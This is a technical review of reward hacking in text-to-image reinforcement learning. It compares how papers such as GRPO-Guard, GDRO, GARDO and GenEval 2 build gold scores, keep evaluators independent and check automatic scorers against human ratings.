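Hong and colleagues' remedy is to add a judge that checks only for artifacts. They use Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an off-the-shelf vision-language model, and tune the question they ask it while leaving its weights unchanged. The first version asked whether the image contained unrealistic artifacts. An automatic procedure then collected images on which the model answered wrongly, had a language model criticise and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that best separated clean from flawed images. The procedure needed about 200 labelled examples. The final question lists irregular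 lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic effects.

The reward is the probability of "no" relative to both possible answers:

R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the reward is 0.75. Because the value is continuous, ArtifactReward gave both images the same score in only two of the 202 pairs. It scored the clean image higher in 161, an accuracy of 0.80, which is the highest in the test. That figure is too favourable if the pairs include the examples used to tune the question, and Hong and colleagues don't say whether they do.

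GPT-4o, which was not used in training, rated images as more realistic when ArtifactReward was added to the training reward. On the WISE benchmark, the 1B model's realism score rose from 0.45 to 0.58 for the HPS run, from 0.41 to 0.56 for the detector run and from 0.48 to 0.56 for the ORM run. Images also matched their prompts slightly better in all three runs. The aesthetic score for the HPS run fell from 0.61 to 0.55, as would be expected if ArtifactReward discouraged oversaturated colour. ArtifactReward's own score is not an independent check on models trained with it.

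These gains don't show whether the original rewards had made artifacts more common. Without ArtifactReward in training, the ArtifactReward score did not rise meaningfully in any run, which would also be true if the artifacts were already present before training. EvalAlign, a benchmark that uses a vision-language model to rate how faithfully images depict real things, allows a comparison with the untrained generator. The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports scores of 0.764 for untrained Janus-Pro-1B, 0.757 after HPS training, 0.783 after detector training and 0.756 after ORM training. Adding ArtifactReward raised all three trained scores to between 0.895 and 0.930.

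On these numbers, ordinary training barely changed how common artifacts were. The rewards didn't measure artifacts, and failing to reduce them is less alarming than learning to produce them because they raise the reward. The 7B results for HPS and ORM are similar, with changes of −0.016 and −0.009, but the rows for the detector run and the combined run are identical to four decimals, so at least one may be a copying error.

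### The benchmark tables tell a milder story

Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, ask GPT-4o to rate each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The overall score gives these weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Hong and colleagues report the following overall scores:

| Training reward | 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
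| None | 0.2783 | – | 0.4685 | – |
| HPS | 0.3587 | 0.3799 | 0.4514 | 0.4881 |
| Detector | 0.3293 | 0.3821 | 0.4689 | 0.4935 |
| ORM | 0.3703 | 0.3964 | 0.4852 | 0.5121 |
| HPS + detector | 0.3787 | 0.4009 | 0.5161 | 0.5225 |

All four rewards raised the 1B model's total score and its separate scores for consistency, realism and aesthetics. In the detector run, GPT-4o's aesthetics rating rose from 0.38 to 0.44, even though the aesthetic predictor's score had fallen during training. Both results may be accurate, since they come from different prompts. But the drop in the predictor's score is weak evidence that training damaged the images, because the predictor scores the flawed image higher in 118 of 202 pairs.

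The results were less favorable with the 7B model. The detector run's total score barely changed, from 0.4685 to 0.4689, because a small gain in consistency offset a drop in realism from 0.547 to 0.517. The HPS run's total ended below the untrained model's. Its aesthetic score rose from 0.55 to 0.65, but realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and consistency from 0.43 to 0.42.

On its own, the 0.017 fall in the HPS run's WISE total could be chance. WISE has 1,000 prompts, so if scores for single images have a standard deviation of about 0.35, each average has a standard error of about 0.011. But the score for image-prompt match on LMM4LMM, a benchmark with two specially trained judges, also fell after HPS training, from 0.542 to 0.521. It rose to 0.557 after detector training. Of all the runs, HPS on the 7B model comes closest to the formal definition of hacking, in which the true reward ends below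 its starting value.

WISE is also an odd test of compositional training. Niu and colleagues wrote prompts that avoid naming what the picture should show, such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" (mooncakes). When they had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts to name the object, the score of Janus-Pro-7B, without any reward training, rose from 0.35 to 0.71. Much of the score therefore depends on working out what to draw, which a detector reward for cups and tennis rackets is unlikely to teach. The detector run's flat score is therefore weak evidence about whether the model puts objects in the right place.

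The starting score is also uncertain. Niu and colleagues measured 0.35 for the same untrained 7B model that Hong and colleagues put at 0.4685, a larger difference than any of the rewards made to that model's score. This discrepancy affects how good a method looks. Jiang and colleagues report that their combined reward raised the 7B model's score from 0.35 to 0.54, a gain of 0.19, while Hong and colleagues got 0.52 with the same method, a gain of only 0.05. Comparisons within one table are therefore safer than comparisons between papers. The protocol is also ageing, and *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) already calls the GPT-4o version "legacy".

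### When a falling score means hacking

Whether a run made the generator worse depends on how much weight each property gets. With WISE's weights, HPS training harmed the 7B model and detector training left it unchanged. If consistency, realism and aesthetics counted equally, the same images would score 0.511 for the untrained model, 0.515 for the HPS run and 0.502 for the detector run, so detector training would look harmful instead. A drop on one metric can't establish reward hacking until someone has decided what the true objective is, and Hong and colleagues' grid doesn't specify one.

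Some losses are harder to justify as trade-offs because another run avoids them. Jiang and colleagues' combination of HPS and the detector scored 0.82 on colour, compared with 0.74 for the detector alone, and 0.32 on positions, which was also slightly higher. So the generator didn't have to give up colour accuracy to place objects correctly. When a loss can be avoided like this, the reward probably left something out. Adding another reward doesn't always help, though. When Jiang and colleagues added ORM to a mixture of HPS, the detector and a question-answering model, the colour score fell from 0.81 to 0.76 and the position score from 0.34 to 0.28.

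In work on language models, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*) separate cases where the training judge wrongly accepts that an answer meets a criterion from cases where the criteria themselves leave something out. A detector that ignores a bare background applies its criteria correctly, and the remedy is to add a criterion, as ArtifactReward does. ORM misapplied its existing criterion on one of the published pairs, for "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", giving the clean image 0.60 and the flawed one 1.0. Adding criteria won't fix that kind of error.

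A generator can also score well on several automatic metrics while making pictures that people dislike. Jiang and colleagues trained one generator with only a question-answering model's answers as the reward, and it scored highest of all their variants on T2I-CompBench's complex prompts. They then asked eight graduate students to rank pictures from four variants by visual appeal alone, with 3 points for first place and 0 for last. This generator averaged 0.22 points, so it came last nearly every time. The detector-trained one averaged 1.78, according to the paper's appendix (the main table assigns that figure to ORM), and two combinations of rewards averaged 1.94 and 2.06. The students didn't judge whether the pictures matched their prompts, so the benchmark gains may be real, but none of the T2I-CompBench scores reflected how bad the pictures looked.

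## Gold scores built from other automatic evaluators

Hong and colleagues tracked eight scores that moved in different directions, so whether a run counted as hacking depended on how the scores were weighted. A single gold score fixes the weights in advance and gives one curve to plot against the reward, as Gao and colleagues did for language models. Without human labels, researchers have to build that score from other automatic evaluators. They have done this differently for three recent training methods, GRPO-Guard, GDRO and GARDO, each time to show that the new method reduces hacking.

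### An average of three preference scores

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, trace much of the hacking in Flow-GRPO to a safety limit that doesn't work. GRPO compares how probable a denoising step is under the updated generator with how probable it was when the generator took it. If the ratio for a step from an above-average image exceeds a limit just over 1, the step stops contributing to the update, so that training doesn't overcommit to it. In a flow model, each step adds normally distributed noise. If an update shifts the mean of a step by Δμ, the ratio r satisfies

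log r = −‖Δμ‖²/(2s²) − Δμ·z/s,

where s is the standard deviation of the step's noise and z is the noise that the sampler drew. The last term averages zero, but the one before it is always negative. The ratios therefore tend to fall below 1, and in the Flow-GRPO run that Wang and colleagues examined, none reached the upper limit. GRPO-Guard adds the missing amount back and evens out the size of the updates across steps. It does not use a KL penalty.

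To measure hacking, Wang and colleagues divide a tuned generator's scores on HPSv2 (a version of the Human Preference Score), ImageReward and UnifiedReward by the untrained generator's scores. The average of the three ratios is the gold score, which is 1.00 for the untrained generator. After Flow-GRPO training on GenEval's reward, the ratios were 0.81, 0.80 and 0.92, which average 0.84. DanceGRPO, the baseline for FLUX.1-dev below, is closely related to Flow-GRPO.

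| Generator | Reward | Method | Score on the reward | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| SD3.5-M | GenEval | GRPO-Guard | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5-M | Text accuracy | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| SD3.5-M | Text accuracy | GRPO-Guard | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| SD3.5-M | PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 23.1 | 1.16 |
| SD3.5-M | PickScore | GRPO-Guard | 23.3 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | DanceGRPO | 0.80 | 0.88 |
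| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | GRPO-Guard | 0.81 | 1.02 |

In the training curves under the GenEval reward, Flow-GRPO's gold score falls while its detector score climbs. The gold score in these curves is probably PickScore rather than the composite, because Wang and colleagues used PickScore as the gold score during training on this task. PickScore fell, as the composite did, ending at 20.4 compared with 21.5 for the untrained generator. GRPO-Guard's curve declines less, but its final gold score of 0.89 is well below 1.00. It avoided only about a third of the loss on SD3.5-M, but all of it on FLUX.1-dev.

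The size of the loss depends on where ImageReward's scale puts zero, which is arbitrary. A ratio is meaningful only if zero means "none", and on ImageReward it doesn't, since bad images get negative scores. Adding 2 to every ImageReward value would leave every comparison between images unchanged, but it would raise the ImageReward ratio from 0.80 to 0.93 and the composite from 0.84 to 0.89, the same score that GRPO-Guard got by reducing the damage.

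The composite is also a weak measure of prompt correctness. Wang and colleagues describe it as a measure of image quality, and they compute it on the PickScore validation prompts rather than on GenEval's. A generator's gold score could fall by 16% while the generator gets better at drawing the number of objects requested, such as exactly four giraffes.

Wang and colleagues also ran a human comparison, with 100 pairs of images for the GenEval task and 100 for the text task. People preferred GRPO-Guard's images to the baseline's for image quality and overall quality, which matches the gold score's ranking. They don't claim a clear win for GRPO-Guard on how well the images matched their prompts. The comparison didn't include the untrained generator, so it can't confirm that the tuned generators fell below their starting point or show when the decline began.

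The composite gold score is least convincing on the PickScore task, which had no human test. The score rose to 1.16 under Flow-GRPO, even though Wang and colleagues saw distorted body proportions and nearly identical faces across random seeds.

The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* also compares the method with Flow-GRPO on the text task when both use a KL penalty of 0.04. The penalty slowed Flow-GRPO's learning considerably. GRPO-Guard learned faster and reached a higher gold score, so correcting the limit seems to help even when a penalty already restrains the generator.

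### A reward discounted for signs of hacking

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, put the reward and the signs of hacking into one number. Their training method works from stored images. It generates a group of images for each prompt in advance, converts their rewards into target probabilities, and trains the generator to favour the images in those proportions. They evaluate the result with a corrected score,

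corrected score = r · (u − 3) + 0.2,

where r is the reward and u is an average of ratings from UnifiedReward, which rates an image from 1 to 5 on alignment with the prompt, coherence and style. Most averages lie between 3 and 4, and the 0.2 only makes the charts easier to draw. If quality falls fast enough as the reward rises, the corrected score falls too.

For the text task, u averages all three ratings. For GenEval, Wang and colleagues had to leave out alignment, as these results on FLUX.1-dev show:

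| Generator | GenEval | Alignment | Coherence | Style | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.618 | 3.297 | 3.619 | 3.238 | 0.465 |
| Flow-GRPO, 680 steps | 0.852 | 3.436 | 3.532 | 3.114 | 0.476 |
| Flow-GRPO, 920 steps | 0.893 | 3.446 | 3.506 | 3.086 | 0.464 |
| GDRO, 700 steps | 0.852 | 3.428 | 3.575 | 3.165 | 0.515 |

As Flow-GRPO continued, the pictures lost detail until they were almost flat drawings, but the alignment rating kept rising because a picture can match its prompt without that detail. "A photo of two trains", for example, doesn't mention a platform or a sky. If alignment had stayed in the average, the corrected scores for the first three rows would have been 0.438, 0.507 and 0.509, with no decline between steps 680 and 920.

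This is a strong argument against trusting an evaluator just because it wasn't used in training. A researcher who tracked only UnifiedReward's alignment rating could have reported that an independent model confirmed the gains. That report might have been correct about the trains, but the rating didn't reflect the lost backgrounds, just as both judges' scores didn't reflect the sunsets in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

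However, dropping the rating means the corrected score can track Wang and colleagues' judgment that Flow-GRPO was hacking, but is not independent evidence for it. They had already made that judgment from the pictures, and they kept the ratings that fell along with picture quality.

The results also depend on the number 3 in the formula. If it were 2, Flow-GRPO's corrected score would rise across all three rows, but if it were 3.1, the score would fall across all three and both trained versions would rank below the untrained generator. The data therefore don't determine when further training starts to do more harm than good. GDRO scores higher than Flow-GRPO whatever number the formula subtracts, because both reached the same detector score of 0.852 and GDRO's coherence and style ratings were higher.

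A user study offers a check on the text task, where text recognition software gave the reward. Twenty-one people looked at 20 sets of four images and picked a winner for text accuracy, alignment and general quality.

| Generator | Text reward | Corrected score | Alignment wins (%) | Quality wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 0.449 | 26.7 | 33.1 |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 0.570 | 33.1 | 33.8 |
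| Flow-GRPO, earlier | 0.87 | 0.548 | 16.9 | 17.9 |
| Flow-GRPO, later | 0.95 | 0.481 | 9.5 | 8.1 |

The corrected score and the participants ranked the three trained generators in the same order. The untrained generator has the lowest corrected score but won four times as many quality votes as the later Flow-GRPO version. Both results can be reasonable, since the untrained generator often misspelled the text. But then the formula sets how much correct spelling makes up for a ruined picture, and nobody asked the participants how they would weigh the two.

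The study also suggests that the last part of the reward gain was worth very little. On text accuracy, 83% of votes were for a tie among the trained generators, although the software scored one of them 8 points higher than the others. In one example, GDRO wrote the correct words at a slant, and the software scored them 0.50. Flow-GRPO made the words large and straight and scored 1.0, but this made the rest of the picture worse.

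### A penalty for images that only the reward ranks highly

GARDO uses other evaluators during training instead of afterwards. He and colleagues reason that a KL penalty is needed only for images that the reward overrates, and that penalizing every image slows learning for no benefit. They look for overrated images by comparing ranks:

U(x) = w(P(x)) − average of w(A₁(x)), …, w(A_K(x)).

P is the proxy reward, A₁ to A_K are auxiliary scorers, and w is the win rate, the share of the other images in the batch that score lower. The two auxiliary scorers are an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward.

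Suppose an image has a higher proxy reward than 95% of the batch, but its auxiliary win rates are 0.2 and 0.4. Their average is 0.3, so the disagreement is 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65. The KL penalty applies to roughly the 10% of images with the highest disagreement, which would probably include this one. An image with a proxy win rate of 0.2 and auxiliary win rates of 0.7 and 0.9 has a disagreement of −0.6 and gets no penalty, because the reward underrates it. Using win rates avoids the scale problem in GRPO-Guard's composite, since adding 2 to every ImageReward value doesn't change them.

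Ties can change what the formula does. GenEval's reward gives full marks to every image that passes, and tied images don't count as wins over each other. Once 95% of the batch has full marks, a perfect image has a win rate of 0.05. The image with auxiliary win rates of 0.2 and 0.4 then has a disagreement of −0.25. GARDO still penalizes the tenth of the batch with the highest disagreement, which by this stage consists largely of the images that the two auxiliary scorers rank lowest. The penalty, which was supposed to test the reward, then acts as a mild form of training on the auxiliary scores.

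GARDO also resets the penalty's reference model to the current generator at least once every 100 updates, so the penalty slows the generator's drift but no longer ties it to the original model. To encourage variety, GARDO multiplies the advantage of each above-average image by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. It measures this distance with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model.

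These are the results for SD3.5-M after 2,000 updates on GenEval's reward:

| Training | GenEval | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 | CLIPScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 28.2 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 28.4 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, penalty on all images | 0.81 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 28.7 | 21.73 |
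| GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 29.4 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached the same detector score as the unpenalized run and avoided most of the damage. The run that penalized every image did better on several quality scores, but its detector score was 14 points lower after the same number of updates. That run also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a separate test without any penalty, leaving out the division raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91.

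He et al. list Aesthetic and ImageReward among their "unseen" metrics, although both help to choose the images that GARDO penalizes. In the GenEval run, scores on these two metrics ended above the untrained generator's, while scores on PickScore and HPSv3, which don't help to choose those images, ended below. One would expect this split if the penalty favoured the metrics it relies on. But CLIPScore, which isn't used for the penalty either, also rose, and Aesthetic rose by only 0.02.

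A second experiment suggests that the split doesn't mean much. When He and colleagues applied GARDO to DiffusionNFT, the detector score again reached 0.95, PickScore rose from 22.40 to 22.59, and HPSv3 rose from 9.70 to 12.17. Without a penalty, HPSv3 fell to 5.66. The method's benefit therefore doesn't seem to be an artifact of its own auxiliary scorers, but only three of the five quality scores provide independent evidence for it.

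The diversity figures need more caution because the training bonus and the test both use DINOv3. A generator could increase the distances DINOv3 measures without producing pictures that people would find more varied. In the DiffusionNFT experiment, measured diversity fell from 21.84 to 14.57 despite the bonus.

In a counting test that relies less on quality scores, He and colleagues trained generators on prompts for one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The untrained generator succeeded 1% of the time, the one trained without a penalty 28%, and the one trained with GARDO's selective penalty 38%. The improvement could reflect better counting or a better fit to the automatic counter, but it suggests that the selective penalty still allowed the generator to learn.

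### How an evaluator loses its independence

When an evaluator is part of the reward, training can exploit the evaluator's errors at every update. Using the evaluator to choose which images to penalize, as GARDO does, also encourages this exploitation, but less strongly.

Choosing a checkpoint, one of the saved versions from a training run, has a smaller but not negligible effect. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and an evaluator scores each with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 0.02. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 0.03 too high. A paper that presents this score as a held-out result reports a gain that doesn't exist. A second evaluator would not share this bias if its errors were independent of the first's and it played no part in choosing the checkpoint.

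Wang and Pang (2026), in *DiffusionRVGE*, show what happens when evaluators move into the reward. Their method estimates useful changes to the generator by relating differences between finished images to differences in reward. When they trained SD3.5-M only on text accuracy, it often replaced the requested scene with large text on a flat background. After noticing this, they added a quality floor and trained again with the reward

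r = text accuracy + 10 · min(q − q̄ + m, 0),

where q is the sum of PickScore/26, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1, q̄ is the average of q for the same prompt, and m is a margin. With m = 0.03, an image whose quality is 0.05 below the group's average loses 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 points. An image 0.02 below the average loses nothing, and one above it gains nothing extra.

| Evaluator | Role in the floor run | Before training | Text reward only | Text reward with floor |
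|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy | reward | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| PickScore | floor | 22.34 | 20.32 | 22.17 |
| CLIPScore | floor | 0.285 | 0.236 | 0.276 |
| HPSv2.1 | floor | 0.279 | 0.198 | 0.292 |
| GenEval | not in the reward | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic | not in the reward | 5.36 | 4.65 | 5.64 |
| ImageReward | not in the reward | 0.85 | −0.93 | 0.87 |
| UnifiedReward | not in the reward | 3.03 | 2.00 | 3.02 |

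Wang and Pang identify the scores left out of the reward, and those scores support the floor. Three of them returned to or exceeded their starting values. GenEval recovered only to 0.51, so some compositional ability was still missing, which could not have been inferred from the recovery in PickScore. The ImageReward value of −0.93 also shows how fragile GRPO-Guard's composite is, since dividing that value by the starting value gives a ratio of about −1.1.

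An earlier version of the floor, which used a loose margin of 0.06 from the start, was less successful. The generator reached a text accuracy of 0.95 within 40 updates, but it did so by putting the text on the same kind of cartoon signboard whatever the prompt. PickScore stayed at the untrained generator's level. The signboard pictures satisfied both the text reader and the quality scores in the floor, so those scores could no longer reveal the problem. Wang and Pang then started with no margin and widened it in stages.

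They tried several other remedies, including a penalty for drift and a fixed quality threshold, before settling on this schedule. If they looked at the four remaining scores when choosing, those scores are not strictly held out either. Inspecting images certainly influenced the choice, since that is how they discovered the hacking.

*DiffusionRVGE* also includes a generator trained on five rewards at once, which matches or beats DiffusionNFT's equivalent on seven of eight metrics. Five of those seven are the training rewards. On the three metrics not used in training, it leads narrowly on ImageReward (1.55 to 1.49) and UnifiedReward (3.50 to 3.49) and trails on Aesthetic (5.95 to 6.01). The overall result shows that the training worked as intended, but only these three metrics test whether it achieved anything beyond its targets.

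### Rewards aimed at known hacks

Once researchers have identified a hack, they can train against it, as Hong and colleagues did with ArtifactReward. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses detectors for known hacks as vetoes. It reports, for example, that some preference rewards encouraged unrequested, garbled text, and that training pushed pictures towards photorealism even when the prompt requested a cartoon. A vision-language model can detect garbled text from a single image. To check for photorealism, it compares the image with one that the untrained generator made from the same prompt. It sees the pair in both orders, because such models can favour whichever image comes first.

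The preference reward z, which is positive for above-average images, becomes

z − v · max(z, 0),

where v is 1 if a detector finds a hack and 0 otherwise. An image with a preference reward of 1.2 and garbled text drops to 0. One with a reward of −0.5 keeps it, and avoiding the hack never earns a bonus. Ban and colleagues chose this design so that the generator couldn't raise its reward merely by satisfying the detectors.

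Even with the veto, training rewards garbled text that gets past the detector. If the text is faint enough for the detector to miss, the image keeps its full 1.2, and training will reinforce it over a similar image that the detector caught. A falling detection rate could therefore mean that the hack has become rarer or harder to detect. The detector was a useful measure of the problem before training, but a different evaluator is needed to check whether the veto worked.

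### Evaluators that share a model or data with the reward

An evaluator left out of training is not necessarily independent of the reward model. PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore are all built on CLIP, so they may inherit the same errors.

Suppose training raises PickScore by 10 points, of which 4 reflect better images, 4 come from an error that all CLIP-based scorers share, and 2 come from errors specific to PickScore. On the same scale, HPSv2 would rise by 8 points and a perfect evaluator by 4. Comparing PickScore with HPSv2 would suggest that a fifth of the gain was false, when the true share is three fifths.

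A gold score built on a different underlying model from the reward can still miss some flaws. When Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore, all three parts of GRPO-Guard's composite rose. ImageReward gained 32%, more than the CLIP-based HPSv2 at 12%, and UnifiedReward gained 5%. Like the quality scores in the original PickScore runs, all three rate one image at a time, so they miss the faces repeated across images.

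Ban and colleagues use Qwen3.6-27B for most of their reward. Starting from that model, they trained a preference reward on about 5 million votes from Arena, where users choose between two images without knowing which generators made them. Qwen3.6-27B also answers the questions about prompt correctness and known hacks. A shared misreading of an image could therefore affect the preference score, the prompt check and the veto at once. A gain on another test judged by the same model would be weak evidence, for the same reason that a second judge from the same family was earlier.

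The final test also came from Arena, but it used new human votes instead of a model of the old ones. Training raised FLUX.2-dev's rating from 1,133 to 1,202. Under the usual rating formula, a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. These votes can expose errors in the preference model, because a voter who sees garbled text can choose the other image. They don't reveal where the tastes of Arena's users differ from other people's, since similar users supplied the training data. They also don't separately measure whether an image contained the right number of objects.

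### Better images and a fresh evaluator

There is good reason to reuse evaluators this way, because training is meant to produce good images and an evaluator can't improve them without influencing training. The quality floor raised the ImageReward score from −0.93 to 0.87 without training on ImageReward, GARDO protected the HPSv3 score, and Arena's voters preferred the generator that had trained with vetoes. Keeping every useful scorer out of the reward would have made the results easier to interpret but the images worse.

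The practical answer is to divide the evaluators before training starts. Researchers can use some in the reward or to select images to penalize, and others to choose settings and checkpoints, but they should leave at least one unused until the method is final. If they change the method after seeing that evaluator's result, they need a different final evaluator for the next version. This separation is hard to maintain across a field because researchers keep reporting the same few scorers, and methods that do badly on them are less likely to become popular, even if no team trains on them.

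The final evaluator should measure something that the others can't. Wang and Pang used a simple one to detect repeated layouts. They shrank each image to an 8 × 8 grid of brightness values and calculated how strongly the grids for different prompts correlated. The untrained generator had an average correlation of 0.05. Two versions trained only on text accuracy had 0.93 and 0.52 after 40 updates. The version with the quality floor, which used the same sampling scheme as the second, had 0.51. Its quality scores had largely recovered and the scenes had returned, but it still tended to put a sign in the middle of every picture.

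## Human ratings as the gold standard

Apart from a few user studies, every evaluator so far has been a model used in place of a person. Compositional prompts should make human raters affordable, because anyone can count four giraffes at a glance. But Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *DynEval*, call human evaluation in general subjective, expensive and difficult to scale, and they trained their own automatic judge without human ratings. Which view is right depends largely on the question raters have to answer.

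### Questions with an answer and questions of taste

To check GenEval's scorer, Ghosh and colleagues had five crowd workers look at each of 1,200 images. The workers first listed the objects they could see, then counted them, named their colours and gave their relative positions. This is how often two raters agreed on whether an image was correct, and how often a rater agreed with the scorer:

| Task | Two raters agree (%) | Rater and scorer agree (%) |
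|---|---|---|
| One object | 99.0 | 95.3 |
| Counting | 90.1 | 82.3 |
| Two objects | 87.2 | 79.9 |
| Colour of one object | 85.4 | 80.8 |
| Two objects, each with its own colour | 85.3 | 79.9 |
| Relative position | 79.7 | 82.3 |
| All tasks | 87.8 | 83.4 |

Counting has a nearly definite answer. Position is less definite than it sounds, since two people agreed with each other slightly less often than they agreed with the scorer. Generators in 2023 sometimes merged the two objects, which made it hard to say which was on the left. Flow-GRPO's detector score also rose most on position, so the largest gain came where the early human standard was weakest.

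A newer study, *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), found similar agreement with a single question. Three raters judged whether each image matched its prompt, and all three gave the same answer for 85.1% of the images. This corresponds to about 90% agreement between two raters, because one of the three possible pairs still agrees when the raters split two to one.

If each rater made independent mistakes on 5% of images, two raters would agree 90.5% of the time and all three would agree 85.8% of the time, close to the observed figures. The majority of the three would be wrong on 0.7% of images. Real mistakes are not independent, because raters get the same difficult images wrong, such as one with a half-hidden giraffe, so the majority is probably wrong more often than that.

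Raters agree less often when they compare two images than when they check one. In DreamSync's pairwise test, all three raters agreed on fewer than half of the prompts, and the option to declare a tie is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Disagreements about realism and appeal are even harder to settle, because raters can't resolve them by counting objects or checking their positions.

For questions with a definite answer, the best automatic judges now come close to people. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) recruited 41 people to answer 365 questions about images from five generators, with three people per question. Some questions were easy, while others took work, such as whether the dice in a picture add up to 131. The automatic judge agreed with the majority on 348 questions (95.3%).

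On 117 of the hard questions, a vision-language model judging from the image alone agreed with people only 68.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 91.5% when the system first drew boxes or guide lines on the image, checked their placement, and used a script to count.

### The scorer that reward training inherited

In 2023, GenEval's scorer agreed with the human raters on 91% of the 860 images on which all five raters agreed. That is good for an automatic metric, but the scorer was already too strict. It scored Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 0.50, while the raters scored it at 0.57. It scored IF-XL, the strongest generator in the study, at 0.61, while the raters scored it at 0.72.

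Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer generators. For each of GenEval's 553 prompts, eight generators produced one image each, and six of them produced a second image from a longer, more detailed version of the prompt. Three raters judged each image, giving 23,226 annotations in total. The raters also answered a separate question about whether the objects were well formed, which made them less likely to mark down a correct but ugly picture.

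The table shows the results with the original prompts. The last column is calculated from the two scores. For Gemini, the scorer rejected 24.6 of every 100 images, and people accepted 17.7 more than the scorer did, so people must have accepted at least 72% of the images the scorer rejected.

| Generator | GenEval (%) | Human (%) | Gap (points) | Failed images that are right, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
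| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | 0 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 18 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 24 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 27 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 42 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 72 |

Human raters ranked Google's Gemini first, but it came third in the automated scoring, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. With the longer prompts, raters accepted 96.7% of Gemini's images. Kamath and colleagues call the widening gap between human ratings and automated scores benchmark drift. They attribute it to generators producing images that look less and less like the detector's training photographs. In one of Bagel's images, the detector misidentified a correctly placed toothbrush as a bird.

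Part of the widening would happen even if the scorer's accuracy never changed. Suppose a scorer fails 10% of correct images and passes 10% of wrong ones. A generator that gets 43% of its images right would score 44%, and one that gets 93% right would score 84%. The gap grows from −1 to 9 points because there are more correct images to reject. These error rates reproduce much of the table but not Gemini's gap, where the scorer must have failed at least 19% of the correct images. The study is therefore good evidence of real drift for some generators, but weaker evidence of a steady decline across all eight.

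Human ratings of the same generator also vary between studies. Raters accepted 57% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images in a 2023 study and 42.5% in a 2025 study. The two studies used different samples of prompts and asked different questions, and either could explain the gap. Human scores are safest to compare within one study, where the same raters answer the same questions about every generator.

GenEval 2 introduces a scorer called Soft-TIFA, in which a vision-language model answers one question for each object, attribute, count and relation in the prompt. The score is the average probability the model assigns to the right answers. Kamath and colleagues measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the vision-language model, AUROC was 94.5% for Soft-TIFA, 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for the 2023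 TIFA method.

VQAScore also drifted. With each of three successive Qwen models, it separated correct from incorrect images well for generators released before that model, and less well for later ones. The growing number of correct images can't explain this decline, because AUROC, which measures the separation, doesn't depend on how many images are correct. Soft-TIFA's performance declined less.

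A scorer that ranks images well can still misestimate the pass rate. People found every element right in 31.0% of Gemini's images for the new prompts, while Soft-TIFA's average was 44.6%. GenEval's scorer had underestimated the same generator.

### An audit of the failures

*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) turns the prompt into a checklist, tests each image against it, and edits or regenerates the image until it passes or the budget runs out, all without changing the generator's weights. The resulting images scored 90.0% on GenEval. GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them (83.7%) to be correct.

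| Task | Failed by GenEval | Judged correct by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One or two objects | 19 | 19 |
| Relative position | 36 | 32 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Colours | 131 | 104 |

The auditor was another model, not a person, but its verdicts are plausible because the human ratings for Gemini imply a share of at least 72%.

The audit provides no evidence about reward hacking, because GPT-5.5 reviewed only images the detector had rejected. If a prompt asked for four giraffes and the detector counted a tawny blur as the fourth, the image would have passed and would not be among the 227. The true rate was about 98% if every passed image was right, but 89%, slightly below the reported score, if one in ten was wrong. Mun and colleagues caution that their figure describes only the rejected images they audited.

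### Correcting a pass rate

Let S be the proxy's pass rate, f the share of passed images that are wrong, and m the share of failed images that are right. Every correct image either passed or failed, so

true rate = S(1 − f) + (1 − S)m.

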